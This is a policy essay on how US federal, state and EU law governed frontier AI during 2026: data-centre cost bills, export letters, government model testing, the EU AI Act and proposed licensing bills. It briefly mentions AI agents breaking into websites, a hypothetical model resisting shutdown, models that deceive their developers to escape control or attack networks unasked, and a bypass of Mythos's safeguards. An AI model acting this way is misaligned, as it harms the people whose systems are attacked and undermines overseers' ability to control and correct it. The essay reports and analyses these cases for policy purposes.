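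Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a "token tax", under which AI companies would pay perhaps 3 percent of their revenue from model use to the government for redistribution. This would bind developers directly. Tax officials could audit the companies' accounts but would have no reason to test their models. A model that a company used only internally would earn no revenue to tax.

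The Treasury could pay out the money through the tax system, as it did with pandemic cheques. The research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients spent more on basics such as food and rent, and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group. That is a fairly small drop in hours for a large payment, but the participants were not people whose occupation had disappeared.

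### The Ratepayer Protection Act

A large data centre may need new power lines and substations, and utilities often spread the cost over all their customers. If a utility with a million customers spent $300 million on equipment for one data centre, an even split would cost each customer $300. If the data centre closed after five years, the other customers would keep paying for equipment that nobody needed. By September 2026, 61 percent of voters opposed building data centres, according to a poll cited in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs* (Gold, 2026).

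The House responded with the Ratepayer Protection Act, sponsored by Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. The Energy and Commerce Committee narrowed the bill to data centres with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts, then approved it on 21 July, BTW Media reported. Google and Microsoft backed the bill, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. The full House passed it 417 to 3 on 16 September.

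The bill sets a strict standard but only requires state regulators to consider it. Under the standard, a data centre would pay the whole cost of the new generation, transmission and local distribution it needed, and give financial guarantees in case it left. Regulators would have to start considering the standard within one year and finish within two, but they could then reject it. Gold explains that Congress cannot force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates. Howland (2026) reports in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that many states were already adopting special rates for large users, and that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" that trend.

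In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called the bill "relatively toothless" and the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the November elections. The options were limited largely because the House had left Washington until after the election, so the Senate could send the president only a text that the House had already passed. The bill also required little of anyone, since it copied a voluntary pledge that technology executives had made at the White House in March. Republicans in close races wanted something to show voters. AI safety rules had no comparable agreement behind them, and President Trump had rejected calls for regulation.

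In the week of the House vote, leading figures in the industry began calling for AI development to slow down. Gold reports that when journalists asked House Republicans what they planned to do about frontier AI safety, some pointed to the electricity bill, which is narrow and does not address safety. Their answer doesn't show that they would have passed a safety law if the electricity bill had not existed. Portuondo and Davidson (2026), in *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*, thought the vote could lead to more action on AI.

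The Senate never passed the bill. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked an attempt to approve it without a vote on 17 September. On 30 September it got 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed to proceed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said data centres should have to cover their costs by law. John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of denying his party a win before an election.

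### The law that passed instead

Heinrich's own proposal, the GRID Savings Act, relied on FERC, which regulates interstate transmission and can issue binding orders. It covered only transmission costs, and only for sites of at least 150 megawatts. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge* notes that the House bill was more aggressive about which costs data centres should pay. The bills differed because of the regulator each chose. A bill addressed to the states could name every cost but could not compel anyone, while FERC's power to compel payment was on firm legal ground mainly for transmission.

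Heinrich also helped to write the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a much larger bill on permits for energy projects. Congress used it to pass mandatory rules on data-centre costs. The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later.

*Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that operators of eligible data centres must now pay all the transmission costs regulators assign to them, and provide guarantees or other funding before a utility builds for them. Utilities may not pass extra retail costs from these data centres to other customers. FERC has 90 days to propose rules. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Heinrich's office, citing a consultancy, estimates that data centres could contribute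 about $55 billion to transmission over ten years. That would be about $35 billion more than under the old policy, though nobody can check the estimate until the rules exist.

The same law will probably increase the number of data centres, because it shortens permit reviews for power lines, pipelines and power plants and limits lawsuits against them. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) calls it "very much a data center bill", because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure. Trump presented the law both as protection for consumers and as a way to compete with China (*Trump signs energy permits bill*, Altoona Mirror, 2026). *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the signing raised fears of another building boom and higher bills in northern Virginia, which already has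 many data centres. The complaint about household costs therefore led to a rule on who pays for AI's growth, but the law containing that rule also makes the growth easier.

### The five questions

| Question | Jobs: layoff reports and automated-management rules | Household costs: the December 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law bind developers? | Only as employers | Only if they operate a covered data centre |
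| Does it apply before release and to internal use? | Not to release, though it can cover software an employer uses on its own staff | It applies to the site, whatever models run there |
| Can officials examine the model? | No, though some can examine a quota or a dismissal | No |
| Must incidents be reported? | Employers report layoffs, not dangerous behaviour by a model | No, but utilities must report electricity sold to data centres |
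| Can officials order a fix or a stop? | They can fine employers, and courts can award back pay | Regulators can enforce payment, but cannot order changes to a model |

The Ratepayer Protection Act would have scored lower still, since its only duty fell on state regulators and utilities.

### Could data-centre rules slow or condition training?

Electricity laws do affect a resource that frontier developers need. An AI chip of the 2023 generation, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site needs about six weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in many American frontier laws. The House bill's drafters chose its definition of a large data centre for reasons to do with the grid, but a site that meets the definition could also train a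 frontier model.

When the Energy and Commerce Committee debated the Ratepayer Protection Act, its senior Democrat called for a national moratorium on new data centres, according to PYMNTS. A moratorium would limit the growth of computing power, but it would not affect existing sites, and developers could build abroad. It would also affect every use of computing. A company short of power might keep training its next model and ration its customers' access instead, which would annoy the public without reducing the risk.

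Conditions on access to power could be more selective. A fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Tonko describes the Power for the People Act, which would have grid operators put data centres in a queue and favour those that bring their own electricity, limit pollution and create good jobs. Congress could add a safety condition to such a list, such as requiring any developer training a frontier model at the site to let government testers examine it. FERC has no expertise in testing models, so another agency would have to certify compliance. Timing is a harder problem, because a site connects to the grid once, often years before anyone knows what will be trained there, and after that the operator can't be penalised by losing its place in the queue. The condition would need to apply for as long as the site ran, with some penalty less severe than cutting off the power. Such a condition would regulate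 frontier AI through an energy statute, and its sponsors would need the same votes as for any other frontier AI law.

### Could layoff reports show what models can do?

In principle, a government that knew which jobs companies were handing to AI would have evidence of its capabilities that did not come from developers. If several security firms reported using the same model to replace staff who look for software flaws, officials would have a reason to examine that model's hacking ability. The question on New York's form about the name of the technology could collect this information.

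The evidence would arrive late, however, because companies buy a model after its release, spend months reorganising around it and only then dismiss people. Officials would also learn little from layoffs about abilities that no ordinary employer pays for, such as helping someone design a pathogen. The most informative employer would be a developer whose models were taking over much of its own research, but it might never file a report, because it could be hiring quickly at the same time and have no layoffs to explain. Asking employers which tasks AI has taken over, as well as how many people have left, would be more useful to officials concerned with frontier AI, and the Department of Labor could ask AI companies first.

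## The national security route

A president who treats AI as a threat to national security can often act without a new law, because Congress has already given the executive branch wide powers over exports, defence suppliers and military purchases. The Commerce Department controls exports and houses the government's testing centre for AI models. The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The Pentagon buys AI systems, and its National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects military networks. In Congress, the armed services, intelligence and foreign affairs committees can all claim jurisdiction over AI. So can the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls and the Korean War-era Defense Production Act.

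### Reporting duties

The Defense Production Act lets the president steer industry for national defence and demand information from companies. In October 2023, President Biden used this second power in an executive order on AI. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

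The reporting duty was binding and began during training, so Commerce could learn of a model long before customers did. But Commerce learned only what the company reported, and it couldn't stop a release. Critics also doubted that a power to survey industrial capacity could support permanent supervision of software developers. No court had ruled on this when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Commerce had proposed a rule for quarterly reports a few months earlier but never finalized it. Trump ended the reporting without a vote in Congress, and a later president could restore it the same way as long as the act remains in force.

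### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The bureau sets performance thresholds that determine which chips need a licence. Export licensing suits chips because few companies can make them and, unlike software, they can't be copied over the internet.

The policy has alternated between tightening and loosening. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended licensing to much of the world and to the unpublished weights of the most powerful models. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and promised a replacement without specifying its form. It later allowed some chip sales to China again in return for a share of the revenue.

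Congress has moved in the opposite direction. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defence authorisation bill. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. The other two measures deal with chip smuggling and chipmaking machines.

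The armed services committees write the defence bill, but these measures still needed the consent of Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that he signalled his support on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. A committee's jurisdiction therefore still matters when measures on its subject are included in another committee's bill. Adding measures to the defence bill is also about as good a way to get them passed as any in Washington, since Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century.

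These controls restrict chip companies more than AI developers, and they hinder Chinese developers most. They may give American companies time to be careful by extending the American lead, as supporters argue, but they don't require companies to use the time that way.

### Government testing and the renamed institutes

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models, and the United States soon created one inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

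The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or free speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and for catastrophic risks he was largely right. Its chair stayed and its staff went on testing frontier models. That July it also launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, which is a concern beyond hostile states and criminals.

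The American institute lost its first director in February 2025 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the centre would do much of the same work, including unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that the journalist Garrison Lovely noticed left out loss of control. The centre also received new tasks with a competitive purpose, such as looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and opposing foreign regulation of American companies.

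Anthropic and OpenAI had let the government test unreleased models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, and by June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements as well. These arrangements do not support the view in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, written in March 2026, which treats the renaming as a decision that testing models before release is not the government's job.

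In both countries, the security label came with a narrower list of harms, but testing continued and neither body gained the power to make companies cooperate. The label may not have caused the narrowing. Both countries had recently changed governments, and a new government that disliked its predecessor's priorities could have changed both the name and the mandate.

The American centre's later troubles have more to do with who controls it. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had recently been asked to report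 there informally. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Being closer to the president may give its findings more influence, but researchers outside government can no longer check them.

### Procurement and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that buys AI can put conditions in the contract, such as safety tests, protection of the model weights or prompt incident reports. It needs no new law for this, though the terms bind only companies that want its business. A buyer can also use its bargaining power to remove a precaution, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in early 2026.

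Anthropic had sold its model Claude to the Pentagon under contracts that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion.

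The legal basis was a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude suppliers whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. Congress passed it amid worries about companies such as China's Huawei and Russia's Kaspersky. An exclusion goes further than ending a contract because it also stops other defence contractors from using the product in their work for the department.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California, ruling on a parallel designation under a different rule, found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority said the department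 "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to keep the model from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments answer for military operations, so commanders can't let a supplier decide which lawful ones go ahead. But the department could simply have bought a competitor's model. The Technology Policy Institute argues that every developer learned from the designation which safety commitments would survive political pressure. Without a law on frontier AI, a developer's own limits on use are among the few restraints on a powerful model, and officials used a security power to penalise a company for keeping two such limits.

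### How Mythos changed White House policy

About a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos and gave access only to a group of trusted partners because of the model's hacking ability. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of leading financial companies to an urgent meeting, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Federal agencies rushed to get the model while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic from its systems.

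According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), administration officials had until then spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had engaged with the subject mainly by trying to override state laws. Now Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The White House drafted an order asking developers to give the government access to new models for 90 days before release, and invited technology executives to a signing on 21 May. Trump called off the signing at the last minute after some of the executives objected. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that he and his advisers worried a 90-day review would hold American companies back in competition with China. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

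*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House order, directs the government to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies, give officials up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

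Commerce has only a consulting role in this procedure. The NSA and the Treasury took the lead once officials described the problem as one of cyber defence, although precedent favoured NIST as the agency for testing models. Personalities may also have played a part, as CSIS connects the Treasury's role to Bessent's own activity since April. CSIS also notes that much of the government's technical expertise is in agencies to which the order gives little prominence.

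### The export order on Fable

CSIS doubted that the June order would change how developers dealt with the government. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took a much stronger step. He sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence, without a general rule or public comment. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered access to Mythos and Fable by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

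Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards to the hacking abilities underneath. On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos. It withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, had meanwhile agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group that the government had vetted.

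The letter's legal basis was weak in places. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as subject to export control. Companies had also relied on three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which Commerce said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but Commerce withdrew it so soon that the question may stay unresolved until the department issues another.

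National security powers let an official take a frontier model off the market in a day, which no law on children, elections or jobs has done. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because officials had run no formal test and had no agreed threshold for danger. The government's quarrel with Anthropic also made the government's motives hard to judge. Bullock objects that officials, caught off guard, improvised with powers designed for something else and gave the company no due process, but leaves open whether the order was wise.

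### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House finished the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that officials can also widen or narrow their reviews without telling the public, because the benchmarks are classified.

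The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Just Security says that a mandatory permit system would need authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block one without it. These claims can both be right, because a developer may lawfully refuse to take part but has a strong reason to volunteer after seeing Commerce switch off a competitor's products with a letter. This pressure gets officials access to models quickly, but it leaves a company with little to challenge in court and the public unable to tell whether officials treat all companies alike.

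The James Madison Institute argues for keeping tests voluntary because any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports that warning to some extent, but the informal system has turned out to be open to the same abuse. A statute with published thresholds and a right of appeal would at least give a company a way to hold officials to the rules.

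### Whether the framing or the event changed policy

The simplest explanation for the events of 2026 is that Mythos frightened people. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia made the general point in September: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). The timing supports him. Officials had described AI as a security matter since at least the 2023 order, and cybersecurity came first on CAISI's June 2025 list. But the Trump White House began to consider licensing AI models, and to plan a review led by the NSA, only after the arrival of a model that could break into the software banks use.

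However, the event does not explain what the response covered. In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly of existential risks from their own products, and the heads of both companies called for a slowdown. Trump replied that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). He had earlier accepted a description of AI as a weapon that enemies might obtain, but he rejected one in which the AI itself was the danger.

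This comparison has obvious weaknesses. Anthropic could demonstrate what Mythos did, while the September warnings were forecasts. A slowdown would also have hurt the industry far more than 30 days of access, and an election was near. AI agents that broke into public websites in 2026 make a better comparison, because those break-ins had already happened and involved hacking. They led to letters and bills, but the Speaker of the House signalled that the House would not act before the election. Nobody had sent the agents to attack an enemy, so there was no adversary to keep them from. This comparison is still imperfect because it is between the House and the White House, and the House is slower in almost everything.

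On balance, Mythos seems to explain why the White House acted in the spring of 2026, and the security framing explains why it put the NSA in charge and tested only for cyberattacks. If Anthropic had instead announced that a model had resisted being shut down, the administration might have done nothing.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want to make testing compulsory and have the Energy Department run it. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would assess both loss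 of control and what an enemy might do with a model. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and in the meantime the department would propose a permanent system of oversight.

The Department of Energy has practical advantages. Its laboratories have some of the world's largest supercomputers and employ scientists with clearances to work on nuclear and biological weapons. Anthropic had already worked with the department's nuclear security agency to test whether Claude could help someone build a bomb. Testers without secret knowledge of weapons can't easily judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, and companies aren't allowed to hold that knowledge.

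If the Energy Department tested AI companies' products, it would have a conflict of interest like that of the old Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated the reactors it was promoting. The department inherited the commission's promotional side, and since November 2025 it has also led the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme to speed up science with AI, for which it needs those companies' help. More recent frontier bills would put the regulator in Commerce, where a similar conflict exists.

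Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. In their letter, quoted by Solender, they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited the break-ins by AI agents. They didn't get a vote before the election. The chip measures moved further that year, perhaps because they burden Chinese buyers and a few chip companies, while the evaluation bill burdens the American developers that the administration has been trying to help.

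### The five questions

| Question | 2023 reporting order (revoked) | June 2026 order and testing agreements | Export letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law bind developers? | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Only those that volunteer | Yes, the one company it names |
| Does it apply before release and to internal use? | It covered training, before any release | Before release, but not to internal use | It came after release, but also covered foreign staff inside the company |
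| Can officials examine the model? | No, they read the company's test results | Yes, if the developer agrees | No |
| Must incidents be reported? | No | No | No |
| Can officials order a fix or a stop? | No | No | Yes in effect, by withholding a licence |

No column includes both a right to examine a model and a power to stop it. In June 2026, the officials who could stop Fable acted on a tip from another company, while those with experience of testing models had no authority to order anything. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would combine the right to examine with the power to stop by making a developer's cooperation a condition of release.

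The export letter is also the only instrument described so far that applied to a frontier developer's internal use of a model. It restricted staff access by nationality, which is a poor guide to the danger. An American engineer could have kept running Mythos inside the company without a licence, even if he was less careful than a Canadian colleague who needed one.

Rivalry with China convinces officials that they should know what a model can do before an enemy gets hold of it, but also that every week of review helps Chinese developers. The second concern prevailed when the June order cut the review period to 30 days, from 90 in the May draft. Thirty days may be enough for a standard set of hacking tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result, retrain the model and test it again.

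Accidents are the most serious gap in this route. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Stone would call this an intentional causal story, and the main federal law against hacking generally requires that somebody meant to get in. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network while carrying out a harmless instruction, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. The NSA's benchmark also misses this risk, because it measures whether a model can attack a network when asked and doesn't detect a tendency to do so unasked. A developer that discovered this tendency during training would have no obligation under this route to tell the government.

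## Laws written for frontier developers, and the EU's product-safety law

The EU and some American states have laws that bind frontier developers directly, so a developer that finds a dangerous tendency in its own model has more to report to the EU or California than to the US federal government. The EU added frontier models late to what began as a product-safety law, while the states wrote their laws to address the risk of a catastrophe and covered little else.

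### AI as a product

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it copied a system that the EU already used for toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set general safety requirements, and standards bodies turn them into detailed technical standards. The manufacturer shows that its product complies before selling it, and national inspectors remove unsafe goods from the market.

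The act classifies AI by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Uses that can seriously affect someone's safety or rights, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, are high-risk. Chatbots and deepfakes carry disclosure duties, and most other uses carry no new duties.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, which is a high-risk use, must manage the risks, check its data for bias, keep technical records and make sure a person can overrule the software. It then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the act's requirements. Most companies with high-risk software may assess themselves, but some products, such as many medical devices, need an assessment by an outside organisation that a government has approved. If the company follows an official European standard, regulators presume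 it complies. It attaches the CE mark, also found on toys and kettles, and can sell the software anywhere in the EU. Afterwards, a market-surveillance authority, the national inspector for such products, can demand the records and order the company to correct or withdraw the software.

This system depends heavily on the standards, but the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties. There is still no real evidence on how well the method works for AI.

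### Why general-purpose models fitted badly

A product's risk class depends on its intended purpose. A toymaker knows roughly how children will use a toy train, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything its customers will do with it. A company that ranks job applicants may well have built its software on such a model. The company would then have legal duties over a model it could not retrain, while the developer, which could retrain it, might never have sold a high-risk product.

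The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when legislators were well into their work, and CSIS recalls that the EU "scrambled to modify" the act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties for the underlying models and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect. That December, negotiators compromised on a separate chapter with two levels of duty.

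Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

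No European standards existed for any of this, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the act, but it has to show compliance some other way.

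### What the AI Office can enforce

The Commission set up an AI Office to supervise compliance with the new chapter, instead of leaving this to inspectors in each member state. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The office can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through outside experts it appoints. Evaluators can test the model through the interface that customers use or, if necessary, inspect its source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines are capped at 3 percent of turnover, as under Article 50, so a developer with a turnover of €5 billion could owe up to €150 million.

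The original frame still limits the chapter, because a product-safety law applies when somebody puts a product on the market. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training. But the act exempts research and development before release, and its preamble excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes unconnected with anything it sells. A developer could therefore have a model do its AI research for a year before the office had any clear power over the model.

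Even so, Europe's experience suggests that a law's initial framing doesn't permanently fix what it covers. Legislators set out to regulate hiring software, and the same statute ended up including a right to inspect frontier models.

### California, New York and Illinois

American state bills addressed catastrophic risk directly, but became less ambitious. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that after the controversy over California's SB 1047, state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener) shows the same change in one bill. In July 2025 Wiener, who had also sponsored SB 1047, rewrote SB 53 based on the "trust, but verify" advice of experts convened by the governor.

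SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on it that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

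Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and trivial for the biggest companies.

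Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, California's law would not require a report. The state laws do cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control, even if no one is injured.

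New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed that June would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final act has no such ban. The act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

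New York put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Neither state had an agency for catastrophic technological risk, so each relied on an existing one. California's choice of its emergency services office makes sense if the main job is responding to emergencies. New York's choice fits a continuing relationship with a few large companies, because financial supervisors are used to asking for records and charging companies for the cost of supervision. Neither agency started with staff who test frontier models, and neither law gives officials a right to test one.

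Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside scrutiny by requiring independent audits. An audit can reveal that a company is ignoring its own framework, but it is less useful when the company follows a weak one.

### The FRONTIER Act in July

The first serious federal counterpart was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, split off from their larger Great American AI Act draft. They introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

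The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the bill's three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report with each new model and disclose critical safety incidents. Thefts of model weights that California's law doesn't cover would count as incidents under the bill. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must also publish a framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and report catastrophic risks that arise from internal use.

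The third tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Companies in this tier must retain an independent verification organisation, a private body federally licensed to assess whether they control their risks well enough. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time. It assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is looser than it may appear, because a model expected to cure several cancers could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

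If a verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's ordinary rules.

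Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June, when the Commerce Department used an export letter to take Fable off the market. The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably make another letter like this harder to defend, though officials could still argue they were acting on other grounds.

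*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomes how quickly the bill followed the June draft, but points out that the bill does not protect whistleblowers. The omission matters because a company's staff may be the only people who know about a theft or a near miss there.

### Three federal proposals in December

By early December, Congress had three proposals before it: Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

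They differ most on approval before release. MONITOR would create a licensing system that requires developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model. Schiff introduced it on 3 December (news release, Targeted News Service). In September he had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In the week Schiff introduced MONITOR, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

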